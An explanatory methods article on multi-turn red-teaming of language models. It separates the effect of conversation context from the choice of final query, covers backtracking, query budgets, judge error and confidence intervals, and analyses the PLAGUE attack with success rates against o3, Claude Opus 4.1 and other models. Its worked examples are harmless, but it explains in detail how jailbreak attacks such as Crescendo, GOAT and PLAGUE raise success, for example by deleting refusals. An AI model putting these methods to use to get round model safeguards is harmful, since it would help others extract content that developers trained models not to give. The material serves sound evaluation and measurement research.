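# Query selection against a fixed conversation context in multi-turn red-teaming

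## What is held fixed and what is varied in a multi-turn red-team test

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out where it misbehaves. To attack a language model, testers mostly write messages meant to draw out replies that the developer trained the model not to give, and they record which messages work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers traditionally used red-teaming to collect examples of bad behaviour, but increasingly use it to produce numbers for ranking models and attacks.

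A multi-turn red-team test has three roles. The target is the model under test. The attacker, a person or another model, writes the user messages. The judge, a model or a mechanical rule, decides whether the target's reply counts as a failure. For example, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three models with publicly available weights, using another language model to play a persistent hostile user and a safety classifier to judge every reply. On the two harmful requests they tried, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% at a depth of 11 in the conversation, and to 15% to 44% at a depth of 101.

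Such a decline has at least two possible explanations. The accumulated conversation may have made the target more compliant, or the attacker may have had a hundred chances to find a message that works. Safe-reply rates by depth cannot separate the two. A tester can begin to separate them by freezing the conversation at some point and trying many different next messages against it. Context building means choosing the earlier turns so that a later failure becomes more likely. Query selection means generating several candidates for the next message and keeping the one that works best.

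### Notation and a harmless example

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task named self-affirmation, in which the target has already answered a factual question correctly and the attacker uses the next user messages to try to make it retract the answer. In one conversation, the user first asks who won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open, and the target correctly names Novak Djokovic. The attacker might then ask whether the target is sure, claim that an official website lists somebody else, or say that three sources disagree. The judge can be a simple rule that checks the reply for an admission of error.

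Write g for the goal, here a retraction. Write h for the context, meaning all user messages and target replies that precede the message being tested; in the tennis case h holds one question and one answer. The attacker, given g and h, draws candidate final queries q1, …, qN. The target, given h and one candidate q, draws a reply r. The judge gives that reply a score J(r, g), equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. (Some judges give a graded score, which the tester turns into a yes or no with a threshold.) The central quantity is then

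p(h, q) = Pr[ J(r, g) = 1 ], where the target draws r given h and q.

The value p is a probability because language models sample their output, so the same message sent twice after the same conversation can get different replies. It also depends on the goal, the target's hidden instructions and its sampling settings, but the notation omits these because the tester holds them constant. Context building raises p by changing the conversation history h, and query selection raises it by changing the next message q.

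Both the earlier conversation and the wording of the final message can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced the multi-turn attack Crescendo, analyzes a three-message conversation that led Llama-2 70b to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The last message had a 99.9% probability of success with both earlier messages in place, and 17.3% without the opening message. When the researchers kept both earlier messages but reworded the last one to name the word instead of referring back to it, the probability fell below 1%. These results come from one conversation on one model, and the researchers estimated success from the first word of the reply, without a judge.

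### Attack success rate, attempts and budgets

Published results usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals for which the judge records a failure, rather than p(h, q) for a single context and query. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, and they show how much the figure depends on what a tester counts as reaching a goal. ASR@k counts a goal as reached if any of k attempts succeeds. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 tasks against GPT-4. The average success rate across all runs was 56.2%, but at least one of the ten runs succeeded on 98.0% of tasks.

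Tests also differ in what they count as an attempt. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024), an attempt is a whole conversation of up to five turns, and it succeeds if any reply is unsafe. The paper's ASR@10 of 97% against Llama 3.1 is therefore based on up to fifty replies per goal. In a test with a frozen context, an attempt is a single final query, and all k attempts share the same h. An attempt can even be a repeat of the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, drew fifty replies to each at a setting that makes output very random, and found at least one apparent failure for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% for single replies, though with a somewhat different judge.

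For this reason, a success rate means little without the query budget, the number of calls to the target that an attack may make. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs different multi-turn attacks under common conditions, breaks this budget down into turns, retries, total interactions with the target, and the number of overall strategies the attacker may try.

The judge's mistakes also affect the measured rate. If α is the true rate of failure, and the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable replies, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge overcounts failures on one target and undercounts them on the other. Query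 selection makes this worse, because an attacker who keeps whatever the judge rewards will also keep messages that only trigger its errors. In the tennis example, a rule that only searches for the words "I made a mistake" would score "I do not believe I made a mistake" as a retraction.

### What "fixed" can refer to

Researchers describe quite different designs as holding the conversation fixed. In the strictest design, called a frozen context, the tester keeps the whole transcript, including user messages and target replies, so every candidate is tested against the same h. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report on OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, uses test problems of this form. Each is a ready-made conversation with an instruction from a privileged source, such as the developer, and one empty slot at a lower privilege level, such as a user message. The attacker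 may only fill that slot.

A looser design keeps only the user messages fixed, and the target answers them afresh on every run. Zhang and colleagues call the corresponding style of attack offline generation, where the attacker writes the sequence of messages before the conversation begins and then follows it. Three of the five attacks they compare work this way, although each can still revise a message that fails. In this design, the context h varies between runs. In the tennis example, the new first answer might be just a name, or it might be a paragraph with the score of the final. It might also be wrong, in which case there is no correct answer to retract.

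The loosest design fixes only the plan, for instance "ask a sports question, then claim that a source disagrees", and the attacker writes new messages each time. Zhang and colleagues separate strategy from message writing because the same strategy can produce different conversations. When they ran Crescendo's message generator repeatedly with high randomness, the conversations took different courses but its strategy stayed the same.

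The choice affects what a result means. Suppose a challenge to the tennis answer succeeds in three runs out of ten. If the tester kept the whole transcript, 0.3 is an estimate of p(h, q) for one known h. If the target regenerated its first answer each time, 0.3 is an estimate of the average of p over many contexts. The probability could have been near 0.3 in every run, or the first answer could have left the target easy to sway in three runs and impossible to sway in the other seven. A defender would want to know which, since in the second case the weakness lies in the first answer.

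### Where the candidates come from

With h fixed, the attacker's simplest way to get candidate queries is independent sampling, which means drawing q1, …, qN from the same distribution, given g and h, without looking at how any of them fared. The calls can run in any order or in parallel. Both the wording of the query and the target's reply are random, so a candidate that succeeded on its only trial may have been better than the others or only luckier. Sending each candidate several times tells the two apart but uses more of the query budget. How fast overall success grows with N depends on how widely p(h, q) varies among the candidates.

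Alternatively, the attacker can rewrite after feedback, drawing each new candidate given g, h, and the earlier candidates with the target's replies and the judge's scores. Every candidate still arrives after the same h, so only the attacker's input grows. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches on the problems with an empty slot, using one attacker model that they had not trained for red-teaming. With the same number of calls to the target, rewriting reached a higher ASR than independent sampling, and the gap widened as the number of calls rose. In the tennis case, if the target answers a vague challenge by restating the score, the attacker can use that reply to write a next message that also disputes the score.

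Rewriting can lead a tester to overstate p by reporting a success from the search that may have been a fluke. To guard against this when training GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues discard all the trial calls, insert the attacker's final choice into the conversation, and judge the target's new reply.

The remaining option is to train the attacker model itself to write queries, rewarding it when its messages make the target fail. Its weights then store what it learned from thousands of earlier attempts. GPT-Red is one such model. EMBER, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains a small model to write the next message for a given conversation. A trained writer may need only one message at test time, but its training also used calls to the target, so it does not necessarily use fewer calls in total than fifty independent samples. Huang and colleagues therefore compare methods by the number of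 distinct queries they put to the target, including those used in training.

### Backtracking

Many multi-turn attacks contain a frozen-context test at every turn, under another name. In backtracking, the attacker deletes a refused turn from the target's context and tries another message in its place. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is possible because the program that calls a chat model sends the full list of earlier messages with each call, so whoever controls that program can leave an exchange out.

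In the tennis example, the attacker claims that an official website lists a different winner, and the target stands by its answer. The attacker then deletes both the claim and the reply, so the next call contains only the original question and answer, followed by a new challenge. The context is h again, the deleted message was q1, and the new one is q2. A run of backtracks at one point in a conversation is therefore query selection against a frozen context, except that the attacker usually stops at the first candidate that succeeds instead of looking for the best of N. That candidate and its reply then become part of h, and the process starts again one turn later. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of Crescendo conversations, describes a backtrack as another try at the same conversational position.

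The attacker can keep the deleted exchange in its own history after it is removed from the target's. Russinovich and colleagues' program for automating Crescendo does this by maintaining a separate history for each. After a refusal, it deletes the message only from the target's copy, so the attacker still has the refused message in its history when it writes the next one.

How much is this memory worth? Novikova and colleagues tested it by taking their own attack apart, on a set of Crescendo tasks with Llama 3 8B as target and on the HarmBench benchmark with GPT-4o. They report ASR@5 averaged over the two:

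| Version of the attack | ASR@5 |
|---|---|
| Deletes failed turns; attacker keeps a short summary of what failed and why | 51.1% |
| Deletes failed turns; attacker sees the remaining transcript and the judge's reason for the last rejection | 48.3% |
| Deletes failed turns from both the target's and the attacker's view | 36.1% |
| Deletes nothing; attacker keeps the summary | 35.6% |

An attacker with no record of its failures is close to sampling independently, and one with a record is rewriting after feedback, so the middle two rows compare those methods inside a full multi-turn attack. The rows differ by about 12 points, but this figure is rough because the Crescendo set has only 15 tasks, and a single task changes its rate by almost 7 points. The last row suggests that the attacker's record helps little if the refusals also stay in the target's context.

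*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) offers similar evidence. Refusals stayed in the context in that study, and only 6.64% of conversations that opened with a refusal ended in success, against 54.7% of all conversations. Part of that gap is probably due to the goals, since a request that is refused immediately is likely to be a harder one. Novikova and colleagues avoided this problem by running every version on the same goals.

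Backtracking is also a large part of these attacks. In the main runs of Novikova and colleagues, the attack rejected about half of all turns, and only 15% to 21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn. They count deleted turns against a cap of 20 calls per conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) instead allows ten backtracks in addition to its ten turns. In Russinovich and colleagues' published algorithm for Crescendo, a refused message uses up one of the ten rounds. A "ten-turn" attack may therefore make ten calls to the target or twenty, with the extra ten all used for query selection.

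## How to separate the effect of the context from the effect of the query

To learn how much of an attack's success comes from the context and how much from the choice of query, a tester has to vary the two separately. In the simplest experiment, the tester measures the attack success rate without context, where the query opens the conversation, and again after a built context h. Each condition is tested with one query (ASR@1) and with N queries (ASR@N), which gives four results.

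Write P(0, 1) and P(0, N) for the success rates without context, and P(h, 1) and P(h, N) for the rates after the context. Then:

- the context effect is P(h, 1) − P(0, 1), the gain from the context for an attacker with one query;
- the selection effect is P(0, N) − P(0, 1), the gain from extra queries without any context;
- the interaction is P(h, N) − P(h, 1) − P(0, N) + P(0, 1), the gain from having both beyond the sum of the two separate gains.

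Published comparisons often fill only some of the cells. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares single-turn and multi-turn success on the same goals with one attempt each, so it fills only the one-query cells. Its single-turn prompts also come from a separate attack model, so the wording changes along with the context.

To isolate the effect of the context, the tester should draw queries from the same pool for the conditions with and without it. Some queries, such as "tell me more about the second one", make no sense as an opening message. The tester can restrict the pool to queries that stand alone, but this excludes the ones that depend most on the context. Alternatively, the attacker can write the best queries it can for each condition, but then the difference in results also includes the effect of the change in wording.

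### An invented example

Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions never to name a rival shop, and the attacker's goal is to make it name one. The attacker can ask straight away, or first spend two turns chatting about where people in the town used to buy shoes. All the numbers for this chatbot are invented. A single query succeeds 5% of the time without context and 20% of the time after the two turns. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Five tries then give:

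| | One query | Best of five queries |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 5% | 22.6% |
| Built context | 20% | 67.2% |

The context effect is 15 percentage points and the selection effect is 17.6. Added to the starting 5%, they would give 37.6%, but the attacker with both reaches 67.2%. The interaction is therefore 29.6 points, larger than either effect alone.

If each query succeeds with probability p, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability P that at least one succeeds satisfies −log(1 − P) = N × (−log(1 − p)). On this scale, the context multiplies the single-query value by 4.35, from 0.051 to 0.223, and making five tries multiplies it by 5, with or without the context. Together, they multiply it by 21.75, from 0.051 to 1.116. The two effects multiply without any interaction on this scale, so the formula gives no reason to conclude that the context makes query selection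 work better.

The interaction in percentage points can change sign when only N changes. With fifty tries, the attacker succeeds 92.3% of the time without context and almost always with it, which makes the interaction −7.3 points. Percentage points are still the right unit for measuring how many more goals an attacker would reach. The log scale is better for testing whether the context changes what extra queries achieve, although it has no finite value for a cell where every goal succeeds. If real data depart from simple multiplication on that scale, at least one assumption has failed; for instance, the tries may have depended on one another or the success rates may have been uneven.

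### Matching the budgets

The table doesn't count the two calls to the target that the attacker used to build the context. With a total budget of six calls, the attacker can make four tries after building the context or six tries without it. Four tries at 20% have a 59.0% chance of at least one success, against 26.5% for six tries at 5%, so building the context was the better use of two calls. If the context had raised the rate only to 7%, four tries would have had a 25.2% chance, and the attacker would have done slightly better without it.

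A context that uses c calls out of a budget of B raises the chance of at least one success if it multiplies −log(1 − p) by more than B/(B − c), where p is the success rate per query. For a two-call context and a 5% success rate without it, a budget of six calls makes that factor 1.5, so the context must raise the rate to at least 7.4%. With a budget of twenty calls the factor is only 1.11, and a context that raises the rate to 7% is worthwhile, because the chance of at least one success is 72.9% with it and 64.2% without it.

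This calculation assumes that the attacker can freeze the context and reuse it. An attacker who can't edit or delete earlier messages in a chat window might have to rebuild the context for every try, so each try would take three calls. Six calls would then allow two tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 36% with the 20% context and 13.5% with the 7% one.

Unequal budgets have a large effect on measured success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna, using 50 harmful requests. The first attack, which repeatedly rewrites the request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of requests. The second, which places the request inside a fictional story, had one try and succeeded on 32%. When they cut the first attack to a single search and gave the second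 five tries, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that controlling the budget changes how multi-turn attacks rank.

Two attacks that receive the same number of replies from the target can still use different amounts of compute. The attacker's model may need extra calls to write each query, and a long context makes every call to the target longer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend counting these extra calls and tokens separately. They also recommend sending the unmodified request as many times as the attack may query the target, to show how much the extra attempts achieve alone. In the four-cell design, that baseline belongs in the cell with N queries and no context.

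### When contexts and goals differ

The 67.2% in the table is based on a query having a 20% chance of success after every context. Suppose instead that the attacker builds many contexts in the same way, and that queries succeed 40% of the time in half of them and never in the other half. The average is still 20%. At least one of five tries now succeeds 92.2% of the time in the contexts where queries can succeed, for an overall rate of 46.1%. However many queries the attacker tries, the overall rate cannot pass 50%. On the log scale, five tries multiply the single-query value by only 2.8, so a tester who looks only at averages might wrongly conclude that the context makes query selection less effective.

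The same split among queries has a different result. Suppose that after one frozen context, half of the attacker's possible queries succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do. Five newly drawn queries, each tried once, again have a 67.2% chance of at least one success, because every draw is another chance to find a good query. Since extra queries cannot make up for a bad context, a tester needs the success rate for each context as well as the average.

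Success rates also differ between goals. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 replies per request under each setting. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where output is most random, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the single-reply rate fell for many requests, while more requests moved from practically zero to slightly above it. Over 49 tries, a small chance per reply is enough to make at least one success likely.

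*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) models this unevenness by assuming that success rates across goals follow a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of goals that the attacker has not yet reached shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. For example, the paper uses α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success rate of about 9%. With those values, a hundred tries per goal would reach about 74% of goals, compared with more than 99.9% if every goal had the same 9% rate.

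Because attacks differ in how unevenly they succeed, their ranking can change with N. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse on the first try than one that uses a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. The ranking of two ways of building a context could also change, so a tester should compare them at several values of N.

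The unevenness also makes it hard to predict success over many tries from a small test. The obvious method puts each goal's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of tries. This treats a goal with no successes in a hundred tries as impossible to reach, even though its true rate may be one in three hundred. Feng and colleagues used a hundred tries per goal to predict success over a thousand, and found an average error of 12.04 percentage points for this method and 1.66 for theirs. They tested only single-message attacks, so it remains open whether success rates across built contexts also fit a Beta distribution.

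The tester needs no such assumption when at least N tries are stored. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks by repeated sampling, uses an exact formula. If k of M stored tries succeeded, a random selection of N of them contains at least one success with probability 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 stored tries and 2 successes, the probability for five tries is 44.7%. The tester can calculate this probability for each goal and context and then average the results, which gives success rates for every N up to 20 from a single set of replies. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that the result describes an attacker's chances only if the tries differ. If the target always gives the same reply to the same message, sending one query twenty times after a frozen context amounts to a single try.

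### Judge errors accumulate over repeated tries

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies and the attacker makes ten tries at a goal, the judge will record at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, even if the target never fails. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar calculation in which a 1% error rate over fifty tries produces a false success on 39.5% of goals. Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. In the four-cell design, these false successes mostly raise the measured success rates in the best-of-N cells, so they look like a selection effect. Judge error can also look like a context effect, for example if the context leads the target to write long replies in character and the judge tends to misclassify those.

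The measured effect of repeated sampling depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 100 replies to each. In their main benchmark, which used one reply per request, none of the three judges had recorded a success. With 100 replies, a rule that looks for refusal phrases found a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language model following written scoring criteria on 50%. An informal reading of the replies put the true figure at about 42%. On that estimate, the phrase rule was wrong on more than half of the requests, but repeated sampling still had a large effect.

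Two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N attacks after correcting for judge error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures. In one comparison, this moved the best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also corrects for precision, but finds that repeated sampling remains much more effective than a single try. It estimates the chance that at least one flagged reply is a real failure, and most runs had several harmful replies.

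With a 2% error rate and ten tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18.3%, but the chance of two or more is only 1.6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge consistently misreads one kind of reply, because its errors will then occur together.

### Retesting the selected query

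Even with a perfect judge, the best-of-N rate does not show how reliable the winning query is. Suppose a tester tries ten queries once each after the same context, and each has a true success rate of 20%. The winning query will succeed on only 20% of further tries. Now suppose instead that half of the possible queries succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do. Any query that worked comes from the better half and will succeed on 40% of further tries. The best-of-ten rate is the same in both cases, so the tester can distinguish them only by retesting the winning query.

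The tester runs the search with one judge, records the winning query, and sends it again after the same frozen context to get, say, twenty new replies. A second judge, not used in the search, then scores them. The share of failures among the new replies estimates p(h, q) for the chosen query without the luck that helped it win. The final check that Wallace and colleagues used when training GPT-Red follows the same principle with a single new reply.

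The second judge should also score the original winning reply, to check whether the search found a real failure. The retest measures how reliably the query causes failures, but even if the target failed once and then behaved well twenty times, an attacker could still have used the first reply.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much success rates fall on retesting. They ran four attacks, including Crescendo, on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower when the judge had to flag an attack prompt in all ten evaluations than with a single evaluation. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so they attribute it entirely to the judge. The test set had only ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate by 10 points. Their criterion is also strict, since a query that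 works 90% of the time would pass all ten independent evaluations only 35% of the time. The share of retests that succeed is more informative than a pass or fail.

A second judge of a different type from the first, or a human reader, would provide a stronger check than a similar judge. For one attack based on repeated sampling, Monteuuis and colleagues found that judge noise did more damage when the same judge both guided the search and scored the result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting replies with a separate scoring model reduced the success rate only modestly, but that model was trained the same way as the final judge, on different data from the same source, so the two may well have shared many errors.

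### Confidence intervals and dependent tries

Suppose a tester freezes one context for each of 30 goals and draws ten replies after each context. The 300 replies are not independent, because replies for the same goal and context tend to succeed or fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives the standard correction from survey statistics. It multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same group. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the 300 replies carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. For a measured success rate of 20%, the approximate 95% confidence interval widens from ±4.5 to ±10.6 percentage points.

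*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the data. If all results in a group are the same, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the calculation gives the ordinary standard error. A tester can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole groups instead of individual replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which edits the earlier replies in recorded conversations, does the same by keeping all the edited versions of a conversation together.

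For the four-cell design, the tester would draw samples of goals, keeping each goal's contexts, queries and replies from all four cells together. Recalculating the context effect, selection effect and interaction for each sample gives an interval for each of them. Keeping the cells together preserves the comparison within each goal, so differences in difficulty between goals do not obscure the effects. If several goals share a frozen context, the tester would draw them as a group.

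Testing more goals and contexts is usually a better use of the budget than drawing more replies. With the same correlation of 0.5, 100 goals with three replies each carry as much information as 150 independent replies, nearly three times as much as 30 goals with ten replies each. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for reliable clustered standard errors. For smaller tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly gave better intervals than the standard formulas. A test on a single frozen context has only one group, so its interval describes that context alone, however many replies the tester draws. Confidence bounds for a distribution of conversations require a sample of contexts.

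Rewriting queries after feedback creates another dependence, because each new candidate builds on the previous refusals. A whole search can fail because it started from a poor idea. Neither 1 − (1 − p)^N nor the formula for stored tries therefore applies to individual candidates. The tester should instead treat each complete search as one trial, start several searches from the same frozen context, and count how many succeed within the budget. The results for the rewriting attack in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison fit this approach reasonably well. One search succeeded on 16% of requests, so the independence formula predicts 58% for five searches, and the researchers observed 64%. With 50 requests and one run of each version, that difference could easily be chance.

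Stopping a search at the first success can also bias the estimated success rate per query. If each query independently has a 20% chance of success and each search allows at most five tries, calculating successes per try for each search and then averaging over searches gives an estimate of 36%. Dividing total successes by total tries across all searches avoids this bias.

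## PLAGUE, which freezes a built-up context and retries the final query

*PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) describes an automated attack that builds a context and then tries one final query after another against it. A tester can replace the part that builds the context or the part that writes the final queries without changing the other. The researchers compared several versions of the attack this way, which gives direct but incomplete evidence of how much each part contributes. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, but its targets were models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

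### From plan to final query

The program first searches a library of plans that worked on earlier goals and shows the attacker model, DeepSeek-R1, up to two of them, preferably from similar goals. The attacker then writes its own plan, a short list of questions that lead from a harmless topic to the goal. The program drops the last question, which usually comes very close to the goal, leaving the attacker free to try other ways of asking.

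The remaining questions build the context. The attacker adapts each one to the conversation so far and sends it to the target. A scoring model then grades the reply out of ten. At this stage the grade depends on how well the reply answers the planned question, not on the goal. If the grade is below 7, the program backtracks and the attacker rewrites the question using the scorer's comments.

Once the planned questions have good answers, the program freezes the context and the attacker writes final queries aimed at the original goal. The scorer now grades the replies against that goal, with four of the ten points for relevance and two each for compliance, practicality and detail. A grade above 8 counts as a success and ends the attack. A grade below 3 leads to another backtrack, and the attacker writes a new query using the failed one, its grade and the reasons for it.

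For the invented shop chatbot that must never name a rival, the plan might be to ask where people in the town used to buy shoes, and then which of those shops are still open. The attacker sends only the first question. Once the chatbot has answered it well, the attacker writes its own query to get a rival's name. If the chatbot refuses, the attacker tries another query directly after the same question and answer.

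The attack may call the target six times in total, including calls for the context, the final queries and any refusals. Bhuiya and colleagues found that a two-step plan worked best. The program drops the last step, so the frozen context is then a single question and its answer. One exchange can still have a large effect, as the opening message did in the conversation that *Great, Now Write an Article About That* analyzes. If the target answers the context question well the first time, five calls remain for final queries, and each rewrite of that question uses one of them.

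### How frozen the context is

PLAGUE's final phase only partly freezes the context. When a reply scores between 3 and 8, PLAGUE doesn't backtrack, so the query and the partial answer stay in the target's history and the next query builds on them. In the paper's worked example against Opus 4.1, the context reply scored 10, the first final query drew a reply that scored 6, and the second, which had that exchange added to its context, drew one that scored 9. In the shop example, the chatbot might admit that there are other shoe shops on the high street, and the attacker could then ask about those.

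The final phase thus selects queries after refusals and builds more context after partial answers. The appendix pseudocode departs even further from a frozen context, because it adds every unsuccessful final query, including refused ones, to the target's history. It also requires a grade above 9 for success and gives the attacker the dropped last question as a suggestion. Bhuiya and colleagues do not state which version produced their results. This affects how the results should be interpreted, because a planner that suggests the final query influences more than the context.

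### GOAT and Crescendo as interchangeable parts

Bhuiya and colleagues generated the final queries with two existing multi-turn attacks, GOAT and Crescendo, each starting from the prepared context.

Before each message, GOAT's attacker notes how the target reacted, considers whether the conversation is moving towards the goal, and chooses one or more of seven techniques, which include fictional settings and instructions about how the reply should begin. In the original design by Pavlova and colleagues, a refusal stays in the conversation and the attacker reacts to it. Crescendo deletes refusals and moves towards the goal in small steps, with messages that refer back to what the target has just written. GOAT can therefore change its approach completely from one message to the next, while Crescendo depends more on the replies already in the context.

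Whether GOAT or Crescendo is stronger depends on the target and the budget. Pavlova and colleagues allowed each attack five calls per conversation, and GOAT had the higher success rate on all five 2023 and 2024 models they targeted. They found that Crescendo needed more turns to reach its peak, so a small budget puts it at a disadvantage (Zhang and colleagues test its ranking under equal budgets more fully). Bhuiya and colleagues allowed six calls and found that GOAT succeeded more often than Crescendo on o3 (44.5% to 31.3%) but much less often on Opus 4.1 (14.2% to 35.2%). They suspect that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.1 against GOAT's conversations or its published techniques, but they did not test this.

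### Results on 200 goals

The test set was the 200 standard HarmBench goals, and the reported figures are averages over three runs. Bhuiya and colleagues use a variant of ASR@2 in which the attacker makes two attempts at each goal, the scorer picks the one with the higher grade, and a final judge assesses only that one. If the scorer picks a failed attempt over a successful one, this variant misses a success that ordinary ASR@2 would count. The researchers' definition of the budget suggests that the cap of six calls applies to each attempt, in which case a goal can use up to twelve.

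The paper gives two measures of success. Binary ASR is the usual success rate, based on the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The other measure, also called ASR, is an average of graded scores based on the earlier StrongREJECT benchmark. A refusal scores 0. For any other reply, the judge rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the two ratings minus 2, divided by 8. A reply with two ratings of 4 scores 0.75, so a set of such replies would average 75% even if the binary judge rejected them all. The judge is also told to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

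The table shows binary ASR followed by the graded average, both in percent. ActorBreaker is a multi-turn attack that plans its questions around "actors" connected to the goal, and AutoDAN-Turbo is a single-message attack that reuses strategies from earlier successful attacks.

| Attack | o3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 23.0 / 27.5 | 61.5 / 68.0 | 88.0 / 95.0 | 13.9 / 19.2 | 85.4 / 90.5 |
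| ActorBreaker | 31.8 / 61.6 | 26.0 / 54.0 | 32.2 / 51.3 | 21.7 / 45.0 | 39.8 / 61.3 |
| GOAT | 44.5 / 58.7 | 66.8 / 79.8 | 93.7 / 97.8 | 14.2 / 22.2 | 93.2 / 95.0 |
| Crescendo | 31.3 / 37.4 | 68.0 / 69.2 | 81.2 / 93.7 | 35.2 / 48.0 | 82.5 / 89.9 |
| PLAGUE with GOAT | 66.2 / 81.4 | 82.5 / 93.1 | 94.5 / 97.8 | 31.8 / 46.5 | 94.2 / 95.8 |
| PLAGUE with Crescendo | not reported | not reported | not reported | 46.7 / 67.3 | not reported |

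The paper's best-known figures, 81.4% on o3 and 67.3% on Opus 4.1, are averages of graded scores. When each goal is counted as either a success or a failure, PLAGUE succeeded on 66.2% of goals on o3 and 46.7% on Opus 4.1. Its lead over the best existing attack was 21.7 percentage points on o3, 14.5 on o1 and 11.5 on Opus 4.1, but no more than one point on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, where GOAT alone succeeded on more than 93% of goals. When GOAT wrote the final queries, PLAGUE did worse on Opus 4.1 than Crescendo alone.

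The two measures can also rank attacks differently. On o3, ActorBreaker is ahead of GOAT by graded average but well behind it in binary ASR. Bhuiya and colleagues report a 32% improvement on o3 over the previous best attack, which they name as GOAT, but 32% matches the improvement over ActorBreaker's graded average. The improvement over GOAT is 39% in the graded average and 49% in binary ASR. The measures differ sharply for FITD, another multi-turn attack, which the researchers limited to six queries per goal. Its graded average on o3 was 65.5%, but its binary ASR was only 11.5%. The binary figures are therefore safer for comparing the effects of context and query.

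### What adding components one at a time shows

To find out what each component contributes, Bhuiya and colleagues began with plain GOAT and added the parts of PLAGUE in sequence. Binary ASR changed as follows:

| Version | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT alone | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| plus backtracking | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| plus the scorer's feedback | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| plus planning | 58.2% | 31.0% |
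| plus examples from the library | 66.2% | 31.8% |

Of PLAGUE's components, feedback is most clearly part of choosing the query. It added 12.0 points on o3 but only 0.9 on Opus 4.1. GOAT's attacker already reads the target's last reply, so the gain on o3 comes from the scorer's grade and its explanation of what was missing.

Backtracking is harder to classify. It removes the refusal from the context but doesn't allow more tries, since plain GOAT also writes a new message after a refusal and has the same six calls. Backtracking added 10.6 points on Opus 4.1 but only 2.5 on o3. One possible reason is that Opus 4.1 was more likely than o3 to refuse again when an earlier refusal was still in the conversation.

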